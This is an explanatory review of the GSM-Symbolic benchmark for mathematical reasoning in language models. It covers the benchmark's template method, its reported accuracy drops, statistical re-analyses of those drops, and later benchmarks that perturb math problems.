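# Benchmarks and studies that build on GSM-Symbolic

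## What did GSM-Symbolic test, and what do later papers cite it for?

GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that Apple researchers released in October 2024 to test mathematical reasoning in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers took grade-school word problems that models already solved well and changed details that should not matter, such as names and numbers, or added an irrelevant sentence. A model that understands a problem should do about as well on the altered version. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) reports that most of the 25 models tested did worse, some of them far worse. The researchers took this as a sign that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason in a formal sense. Others have since disputed the statistics, built their own benchmarks on the same idea, and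 used the problems for purposes largely unrelated to the original argument.

### From GSM8K to templates

GSM-Symbolic's problems come from GSM8K, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all solvable with the four basic operations of arithmetic. By 2024 the best models answered about 95% of the test problems correctly. That figure is hard to interpret because GSM8K is public and very popular, so its test problems may have ended up in the models' training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it could let a model recall answers instead of working them out. A fixed test also gives only one score per model, which doesn't show how the score would change if the problems were worded slightly differently.

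A template avoids both difficulties. The conference version of GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a problem about Sophie, who gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube (14). In the template, "Sophie" becomes a variable that can take any name from a list, and the nephew can become a cousin or a brother. The three counts become x, y and z, each ranging from 5 to 100, and x + y + z plus the answer must equal the total. The worked solution uses the same variables, so a computer can generate a new problem and its correct answer together.

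In this example, the total must be at least 100 and the answer at least 85, so both are always larger than the original total of 62 and answer of 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K, but they doubt that arithmetic explains much. When they checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it, a small Google model, wrote in its solutions, 98.3% were right on GSM-Symbolic and 98.9% on GSM8K.

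Many templates also need a divisibility rule to keep the answer a whole number. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reprints a template about a cook who peels shrimps at a steady rate and then sautés them in batches. If the cook peels 120 shrimps at 6 per minute and sautés them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, the job takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. The template requires the number of shrimps to be divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size.

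Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 randomly chosen test problems and generated 50 variants of each, for a total of 5,000 problems. They read ten variants per template by hand and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models got right. They then grouped the variants into 50 tests, each with one version of every problem. They tested 25 models, ranging from small open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each prompt began with eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step working before the answer (a chain of thought).

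### What happened to the scores

The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 25 models. M1 questions have one clause fewer than GSM-Symbolic questions, P1 questions have one more, P2 questions have two more, and NoOp questions have one irrelevant statement added.

| Model | GSM8K, full test | M1 | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
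| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores varied across the 50 parallel tests, even though the tests require the same reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 percentage points, and those of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 15. Changing only the names did little harm. GSM-Symbolic reports that Gemma2-9b-it scored 87.0% on the 100 original problems, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Some models did not follow this pattern. Phi-3-medium scored 89.0% with new numbers, the same as on the originals, and fell only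 when the names changed as well. Llama3-8b-instruct's scores barely moved under any of the changes. The abstract's claim that performance declines when only the numbers change holds for four of the six models in this comparison.

GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Accuracy was lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K by 9.2 points for an early Mistral model, 2.2 for o1-preview and 0.3 for GPT-4o. Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the 100 matching originals. The exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Llama3-8b. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, since a model that had seen the original problems would have an advantage only on those. Critics later disputed on statistical grounds whether drops of this size exceed chance.

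The count of 25 is also a little high. Gemma2-9b and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores in five of the seven columns of the full results table. In one of the other two, the untuned version scores lower on the easier M1 problems (71.2%) than on GSM-Symbolic itself (79.1%). Several other pairs of models also share scores. The repeated scores look like a copying error, though the OpenAI models are not affected.

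GSM-Symbolic also tests how accuracy changes as problems gain clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after ten minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. M1 removes the price drop, which makes the answer $36. P1 adds a second drop, to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes it $24. P2 also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18. Each added clause changes the answer. Accuracy generally fell as clauses were added, and for small models it fell faster with each one. Gemma2-9b-it lost 11 points from GSM-Symbolic to P1 and another 26 from P1 to P2, while GPT-4o lost 7 points over both steps and o1-preview did not decline. Extra training did not prevent this decline in the one small model tested. After training on 10,000 P1 problems, Phi-3.5-mini was slightly better at P1 but worse at P2.

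GSM-NoOp, the part of the study that adds an irrelevant clause to each problem, produced the largest drops in accuracy and the best-known example. In that example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count. o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Another problem gives current prices and includes a remark that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the bill. The GSM-NoOp problems were not released with the rest of the study's data.

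With one such distractor added to each problem, Phi-3-mini scored almost 66 points lower than on GSM8K, which is the source of the abstract's "up to 65%". GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 17.5. GPT-4o lost only 0.3 points to new names and numbers, so the distractor result is the most striking in the paper.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then replaced the eight worked examples with eight solved variants of the same problem, without the distractor, to show the models the right steps. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%. But Gemma2b, one of the weakest models in the study, jumped from 4.7% to 48.3%, and an early Mistral model from 16.2% to 62.5%. GSM-Symbolic calls this "a very notable observation" but doesn't explain it. Perhaps the weaker models copied the steps in the examples, while the stronger ones worked the problem out themselves and were misled by the extra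 sentence. The weaker models' gains fit poorly with the paper's general claim that worked examples cannot fix the problem.

### What the authors concluded

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent, human or machine, "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". Novelty is the most important part of the definition because it excludes both recalling a solution and imitating steps the agent has met before. A model that produces flawless working by copying a familiar pattern is therefore not reasoning by this definition.

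GSM-Symbolic argues that a solver that understood the structure of a problem would perform just as well when the numbers changed, and would ignore the size of the kiwis. Both changes affected the models' performance, so the paper infers that they were probably searching for similar problems in their training data and reproducing the steps that went with them. In the kiwi case, a mention of some items that differ from the rest usually comes before a subtraction, and the models subtracted. The strength of the claim varies within the paper. In the abstract, the hypothesis is that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", while in the conclusion their reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

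The results are not equally strong evidence that models lack reasoning. Longer problems are harder for people too, so almost any imperfect solver would be expected to do worse on P1 and P2, and o1-preview did not. Whether the spread across variants is surprising depends on how consistent a real reasoner would be. GSM-Symbolic states that such a spread would not be expected from a grade-school student who understood the mathematics, but it reports no test of students. The distractor results are hard to interpret because school problems rarely contain useless information, as GSM-Symbolic also notes about training data. A solver who assumes that every sentence matters might subtract the small kiwis on purpose, which would be a bad habit learned from examples but not obviously an absence of reasoning.

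### Earlier tests of the same kind

Researchers were altering test problems before October 2024, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge several predecessors. GSM-IC (Freda Shi and colleagues, 2023) showed that irrelevant context lowers accuracy on maths problems. GSM-Plus (2024) is a fixed collection of altered GSM8K problems. To catch models that had overfitted to GSM8K, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1K (2024), a private set of new problems in the same style. Functional MATH (Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) rewrote problems from MATH, a harder benchmark of competition mathematics, so that a program can generate variants of them.

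The Alice in Wonderland test, which first circulated in June 2024, is perhaps the most similar to GSM-Symbolic. Its one-line template is: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-4 was almost always right with one choice of numbers and almost always wrong with another. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better on average, but their accuracy still fluctuated.

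GSM-Symbolic's contribution was to combine templates for the most widely used maths benchmark, enough variants to treat a score as a distribution, and a distractor test on the same problems.

### How later papers use it

Some papers cite GSM-Symbolic only because they use it as a maths test. *ExpHarness* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores lessons from past tasks and supplies them to a model whose parameters stay fixed. GSM-Symbolic is one of the paper's ten single-turn benchmarks, alongside tests of coding and general knowledge. With the stored lessons, Llama-3.1-8B's score on it rose from 62.67% to 90.00%. The paper does not compare results on original and altered problems, which is the comparison GSM-Symbolic was designed for.

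The comparison does matter to Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model begin a solution, planted an error in its working, such as a wrong price or a swapped operator, and measured how often the model identified the error and recovered. Good recovery on GSM8K might only reflect prior exposure to the problems, so they tested 100 GSM-Symbolic variants and the 100 GSM8K problems they were based on. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 41% of cases on the variants and 40% on the originals, and Qwen 2.5 72B in 46% and 39%, which gives no sign that familiarity explained their recovery. DeepSeek-R1 recovered less often on the variants (80%) than on the originals (90%), but with only 100 problems that gap is suggestive at best.

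A third group cites the paper as evidence that models are fragile. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) do this, but they also criticise GSM-Symbolic for changing wording and numbers together, which makes it impossible to tell which change lowered the scores. The criticism fits the headline scores but overlooks the separate tests that changed only names or only numbers. Before building their own benchmark, they ran GSM-Symbolic on 21 newer models and wrote that all of them dropped, but their table has two exceptions. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 3 points higher on the variants than on GSM8K, and one Nvidia model's two scores were within 0.05 points of each other. The median fall was 2.3 points. Phi-4-reasoning did as well on P2 (about 91%) as on the plain variants (about 90%). The table also mislabels the GSM8K test set as "GSM1k", the name of a separate benchmark by Zhang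 and colleagues. The newer models, most of them small, look rather less fragile in these results than the citation suggests.

Finally, researchers have used the templates to generate new problems. In May 2026, Mondorf and colleagues at Meta took all 100, lengthened the lists of names and objects, and searched for the variants most likely to make a given model fail. They describe the templates correctly in the body of their paper, but in an appendix they write that P1 and P2 add one or two "irrelevant sentences", which describes GSM-NoOp. The clauses added in P1 and P2 are relevant. In the phone call problem, they change the bill from $31 to $24 and then to $18. The error doesn't affect the paper's results, because Mondorf and colleagues used only the plain templates. But a reader who relied on it would wrongly attribute Gemma2-9b-it's fall to 41.8% on P2 to distraction rather than to longer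 problems.

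## Does the drop on renumbered problems survive re-analysis?

Most models scored a few points lower on the GSM-Symbolic variants than on the original problems. But there were only 100 originals, so the scores on them were partly luck. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this objection in a blog post in November 2024, a month after the study appeared. In 2025 the blog track of ICLR, the conference that accepted GSM-Symbolic, published their revised version as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*.

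### How much scores vary by chance

Suppose a model solves each question with probability p. On tests of N questions, it averages Np correct answers, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of √(Np(1−p)). Phi-3.5-mini solved 82.1% of the variants, so its standard deviation on 100 questions should be √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8. Across 50 tests, the best and worst scores usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 17 points here. The gap in the study was about 15 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

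The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the answers are independent, but some templates are much harder than others. This narrows the spread, because a problem that a model always solves adds no variation. If Phi-3.5-mini always solved half the templates and solved the rest 64.2% of the time, its average would still be 82.1%, but its standard deviation would be 3.4, the same as in the study. This split is hypothetical. Ivanova and colleagues could not check the real one because the study's results for individual questions are not public.

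They use the same formula to explain why scores varied more on harder problems. Because p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5, a model's scores should vary more from test to test when its accuracy falls from 88% to 45%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had interpreted the growing variation as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder. The formula may not explain all of it, though. On 100 independent questions, the expected standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points, but Phi-3.5-mini's was 6.3 on the problems with two added clauses. Scores on tests of 50 questions would vary that much, but the GSM-Symbolic paper describes tests of 100.

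In a later revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a real reasoner should not behave like a coin toss. They imagine a student who has mastered grade-school maths but knows no high-school maths, taking a test with ten questions of each kind. The student scores 10 out of 20 every time, whereas a coin-toss model with p = 0.5 predicts a score that varies. By the same logic, a model that solves a problem should solve it again when only the names change. Gemma2-9b often did not. Arithmetic cannot be the reason, because the numbers stayed the same.

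This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the spread is unsurprising, since chance variation of this size means that the model is inconsistent, and a perfect reasoner would not be. But the spread is weak evidence of pattern matching, because a solver that understood every problem and made occasional mistakes would also be inconsistent.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drop was significant by comparing the 50 variant scores with the score on the originals, which they treated as exact. But the original score comes from a single test of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88 on it and could easily have scored 84 or 92. The average of its 50 variant scores is 5.9 points lower and has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so treating the 88 as exact makes the gap 12 standard errors. By the same method, about three-quarters of the 50 variant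 scores would differ "significantly" from their own average.

Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for luck in both scores. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were equally good at both sets. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally called significant. Tested individually, 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) and one did significantly better (Llama3-8b). Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reject those assumptions. More generally, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula gives error bars that are too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

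Two of the four significant results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, probably come from the apparent copying error in the study's results table. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran both untuned models. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, so its 24-point drop disappeared. Llama-3-8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, so the only significant improvement became a decline.

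Tests on single models can also miss a small drop that many models share. Ivanova and colleagues tested groups of seven models, chosen to be as unrelated as possible, with a method that checks whether falls in scores outweigh rises. The p-value was 0.047 for the group containing the largest model from each family and 0.078 for the group containing the smallest. They call this weak evidence of a real drop. On GSM-NoOp, the p-value was 0.016 for both groups, the lowest possible with seven models, and all 25 models did significantly worse when tested individually.

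Even unrelated models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems were slightly easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants, whether or not it had seen the originals in training.

### Were the new numbers harder?

The original problems may well have been easier than the renumbered versions. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the template for the toy-counting problem cannot generate the original, because the original's numbers fall below the template's ranges. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values met each template's conditions, such as adding up correctly, but evidently did not check that they fell within its number ranges.

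Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this lowers accuracy. They gave two models plain addition problems, measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and used the result to predict accuracy on the three calculations in the toy problem. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller, more natural ones. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover only one of the 100 templates, and the one for Phi-3.5-mini may be too pessimistic, because the fitted curve gives it only about 97% accuracy on sums of two single-digit numbers.

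Mirzadeh and colleagues address arithmetic in an appendix to the conference version. They explain that they widened the number ranges because many combinations of numbers break a template's conditions and they needed 50 valid ones. They tested Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium on at least 1,000 calculations for each operation and answer length, and both models were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits. They note that the problems with added clauses contain numbers of about the same size, yet models do far worse on them.

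That last point shows that number size cannot explain the fall on longer problems. It does not rule out number size as a cause of the smaller fall from the originals to the variants, where the numbers did get larger. Small differences in arithmetic accuracy also add up over a solution. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of equations correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a solution has four equations and the errors are independent, the model has a 95.7% chance of getting all four right on GSM8K and a 93.4% chance on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic might then account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

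### A separate baseline for each template

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the study's open models again, which gave them results for every question. That let them use a more sensitive test. Fisher's test ignores which template a question came from, so the large differences in difficulty between templates blur the comparison. A mixed model gives each template its own baseline and asks how much a model's chances change between the original and the variants of the same template:

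log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × Variant + u

Here, Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, u is the template's own baseline, and b is the effect of interest. Including u makes the test more sensitive because it compares each template with itself, like weighing the same people before and after a diet instead of weighing two different groups. If all questions are treated as independent, Llama-3-8B's drop of 7.6 points is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is not significant. With a baseline for each template, the p-value was 0.026.

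To get these p-values, Długosz and colleagues resampled the 100 templates 2,000 times per model, refitted the equation each time, and counted how often b changed sign. They adopted this method after some single fits failed to converge and reviewers asked for further checks. Ten models had significant results with single fits, and eight still did after resampling. All eight did worse on the variants.

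The table gives accuracy in percent for those eight. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer halve on the variants, for example from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to 2 to 1 (67%). The last two columns give results corrected for the size of the numbers.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | p-value | Odds ratio, corrected | p-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.31 | <0.001 |
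| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 |

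Eight of the 20 models had significant drops, a higher proportion than earlier critics found, although Długosz and colleagues present this result as evidence against GSM-Symbolic. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the median drop across all 20 was 5.8 points. Two more models lost about 7 points and narrowly missed significance. With only 100 original problems, the analysis would often miss a real drop of 3 or 4 points, so a non-significant result does not show that a model's accuracy stayed the same.

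Running 20 tests at the 0.05 level should produce about one false positive even if no model's performance really changed. The Holm-Bonferroni correction accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests, and only Phi-2's drop remains statistically significant after it is applied.

### How much does number size explain?

Długosz and colleagues also confirmed that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12, so at some cut-off the share of numbers below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. The p-value was below 0.001, though the test treats all the numbers as independent even though 50 variants share each template. Długosz and colleagues write that this contradicts the original paper's statement that the range of numbers "does not increase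 significantly". However, the original analysis covered digits in the answers, while theirs covered whole numbers in the problem texts.

The re-analysis corrected for number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives 5.1. One of its variants contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, which gives 7.4. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's answer to that variant shows how hard it can be to separate arithmetic from reasoning. The model added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 from 158 instead of the other way round, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

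After the correction, the drop was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight models: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. However, a drop can lose significance without going away. Gemma-2b's odds ratio, for example, only moved from 0.42 to 0.49. Number size seems to explain about half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop and rather less of the drops in the other three.

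Długosz and colleagues then tried four other prompts on the eight models. Two reworded the worked examples, and two asked for a short Python program that a computer then ran. For five models, the drop was not significant with any of the four. But smaller drops did not always come from better scores on the variants. With one rewording, Phi-3.5-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 0.2, mostly because its score on the originals fell from 87% to 73%. The model may have learnt the originals in the standard format, or it may have handled the new format badly.

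When the models wrote code, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of them. Phi-2 benefited most, with its accuracy on the variants rising from 39.7% to as much as 66.6%, and its drop was no longer significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2's main weakness is arithmetic. But correcting for number size had removed little of Phi-2's drop, so either the logarithms are a crude measure of difficulty or writing code also helps in other ways.

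Długosz and colleagues find no explanation except patterns learnt in training for two models, Gemma-2-9b and the maths-trained Mathstral-7B. Both dropped significantly only with the standard prompt, and correcting for number size made little difference. The researchers reach this conclusion by elimination, and they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to formatting could produce the same results. Their study covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from the original 2024 list, and leaves out the problems with added clauses or distractors.

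### Does writing code protect a newer model?

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants and their originals. The model attempted each problem three ways: with written working, with a single program, and with a program built and run step by step. In the table, "broke" counts problems the model got right in the original but wrong in the variant, and "fixed" counts the reverse.

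| Method | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Drop (points) | Broke | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written working | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step program | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

The single program was the least robust method, contrary to Kutakh's prediction, but the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.096). They also depend heavily on one template, in which Allan buys some cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". It is unclear whether "the number of cannolis" means the ones he bought or all the ones he now has. Both code methods failed 9 of this template's 11 variants, and written working failed 2.

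At scores this high, flaws in the problems start to matter. In another template, Pat plants flowers that are 12 inches wide in a 111-foot bed, leaving 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already has 17 flowers and buys the rest at $6 each. All three methods consistently gave an answer of about $162, but the answer key gives $342. Kutakh suggests that the model misunderstood the problem, but allows that the dataset might be at fault. The model's answer looks better than the key's, because each flower and its gap take up 2.5 feet, so about 44 fit and Pat needs 27 more, which cost $162. The key's answer follows only if the width of the flowers is ignored.

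The two studies do not really conflict. Długosz and colleagues found that code helped small, older models whose arithmetic was unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 already handles grade-school arithmetic well, so code has few mistakes to correct, and code cannot fix a solution that sets up the wrong calculation. The model's drop on renumbered problems was small with every method, though Kutakh notes that its training data may include GSM-Symbolic, which was public before the cutoff.

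## How did later benchmarks change the problems, and what did they find?

New names and numbers lower the score of a capable small model like Claude Haiku 4.5 by only a point or two. Researchers who wanted a tougher test have changed the problems in other ways. One project searches GSM-Symbolic's templates for the values most likely to cause a mistake, and another gradually rewords the 100 original problems, pads them or adds contradictions. With the same aim, other researchers have altered competition problems so that the familiar method fails, or used computers to generate arithmetic problems of any length.

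### Searching the templates for hard values

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew their variants at random. Mondorf and colleagues argue that this makes models look better than they are, because a random sample can miss the variants that a model fails. Their method, logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS), searches for those variants within each template's rules, so the solution steps stay the same.

The search needs a measure of how hard a variant is for a particular model. Mondorf and colleagues first collect 200 of the model's correct answers to other variants of the same template. For each answer, they average the model's internal activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, which gives one vector, h. The 200 vectors have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they spread around the mean. The difficulty of a new variant is the Mahalanobis distance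 between the model's answer to it and this cloud of correct answers:

difficulty = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

A large distance means the model's working looks unlike its usual correct working. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer by Llama-3.1-8B, the wrong answer has the larger distance 80% of the time. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is to the model, does worse than chance, ranking the pair correctly only 44% of the time.

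The search starts from one problem and changes one name or number at a time. A low-compute score based on the problem's text helps narrow the candidates to 16. The model answers those, and the 16 hardest problems found so far go into the next round. By the sixth of 15 rounds, Llama-3.1-8B was getting every problem in the current set wrong on the median template.

Mondorf and colleagues tested seven open, non-reasoning models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower across all the variants tried during the search than on the original GSM8K problems, and 9.7% lower on the same number of random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop across the search variants, 2.3%, but solved only 42% of the hardest 5% of them.

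These are close to worst-case figures. The search favours variants whose answers look wrong, so it would find failures in any model that makes occasional mistakes. It shows that the failures exist but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see them. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the models rely on superficial cues and may have seen the original problems in training. Awkward arithmetic could also explain some of the failures. Qwen-2.5-7B typically made minor calculation errors at medium distances, and its working went badly wrong only at large distances.

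Mondorf and colleagues found that training a model on the hardest variants helped more than training it on the easiest. Llama-3.1-8B initially scored 69.3% on a test set of variants. They then trained copies of it on variants it had got wrong, sorted by difficulty. The score rose to 72.9% after training on the easiest third and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. However, the test set has ten variants per template and up to 1,000 in all, so it appears to use the same 100 templates as the training set, and the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

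### Graded changes to the 100 original problems

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, uses the original wording of the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. A language model wrote 5,673 altered versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks kept 4,473 of them. Six kinds of change leave the answer the same: paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflict with the task. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to say that it can't be answered.

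Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. The table lists every kind of change that made a model collapse, with the level in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered problems (%) | Changes that caused a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | Conflicting instructions (5), unanswerable questions (3) |
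| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | Conflicting instructions (5), unanswerable questions (3) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | Irrelevant sentences (1), conflicting instructions (2), padding (3), unanswerable questions (3) |
| Phi4-mini | 72.3 | Typing errors (2), conflicting instructions (4), unanswerable questions (5) |

No model's performance collapsed when problems were paraphrased or reformatted. The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also performed well when irrelevant sentences were added. On those problems, Golsefid's stability score, an average that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, was 97% for o4-mini and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, about the same as their accuracy on the unaltered problems.

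Averaged over all seven kinds of change, accuracy at level 5 was much lower, at 65% for o4-mini and 46% for Gemini. Part of this fall comes from the unanswerable questions, where the five levels are five different types of question and level 5 contains those with an impossible premise. The three commercial models recognised only 7–8% of these and calculated a number for most of the rest. Conflicting instructions probably explain much of the remaining fall, since Gemini scored 19 points below o4-mini overall even though the two did about equally badly on impossible premises.

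The models were far better at flagging missing information, which they did 92–95% of the time. So they could decline to answer, even though the prompt asked for a number. They may treat school problems as sensible by default, much as a model that subtracts the small kiwis may treat every sentence as relevant. The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable, because GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, also judged the responses to unanswerable questions.

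### Changing the problem so that the old method fails

A model that has memorised a method can still solve a problem with new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes simple changes, after which the original method still works, from hard changes, after which it doesn't. It cites GSM-Symbolic as one of several benchmarks that make only simple changes. Twelve doctoral students rewrote 279 problems from the top difficulty level of MATH, the collection of competition problems that Functional MATH also rewrote. They wrote two versions of each, one with a simple change and one with a hard change, altering as few words as possible.

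In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 of the 720 meet the condition and the probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

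Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that the three presenters must be sitting in a row, but missed that the second presenter must also be in the middle, and answered 1/12. It was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute three of its 10 errors (30%) to this return to the original problem.

The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 18 models tested. The models were not allowed to run code, because a short program can solve many of the problems by brute force.

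| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The abstract reports drops of 16.49% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. These are the differences in percentage points between the simple and hard versions. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

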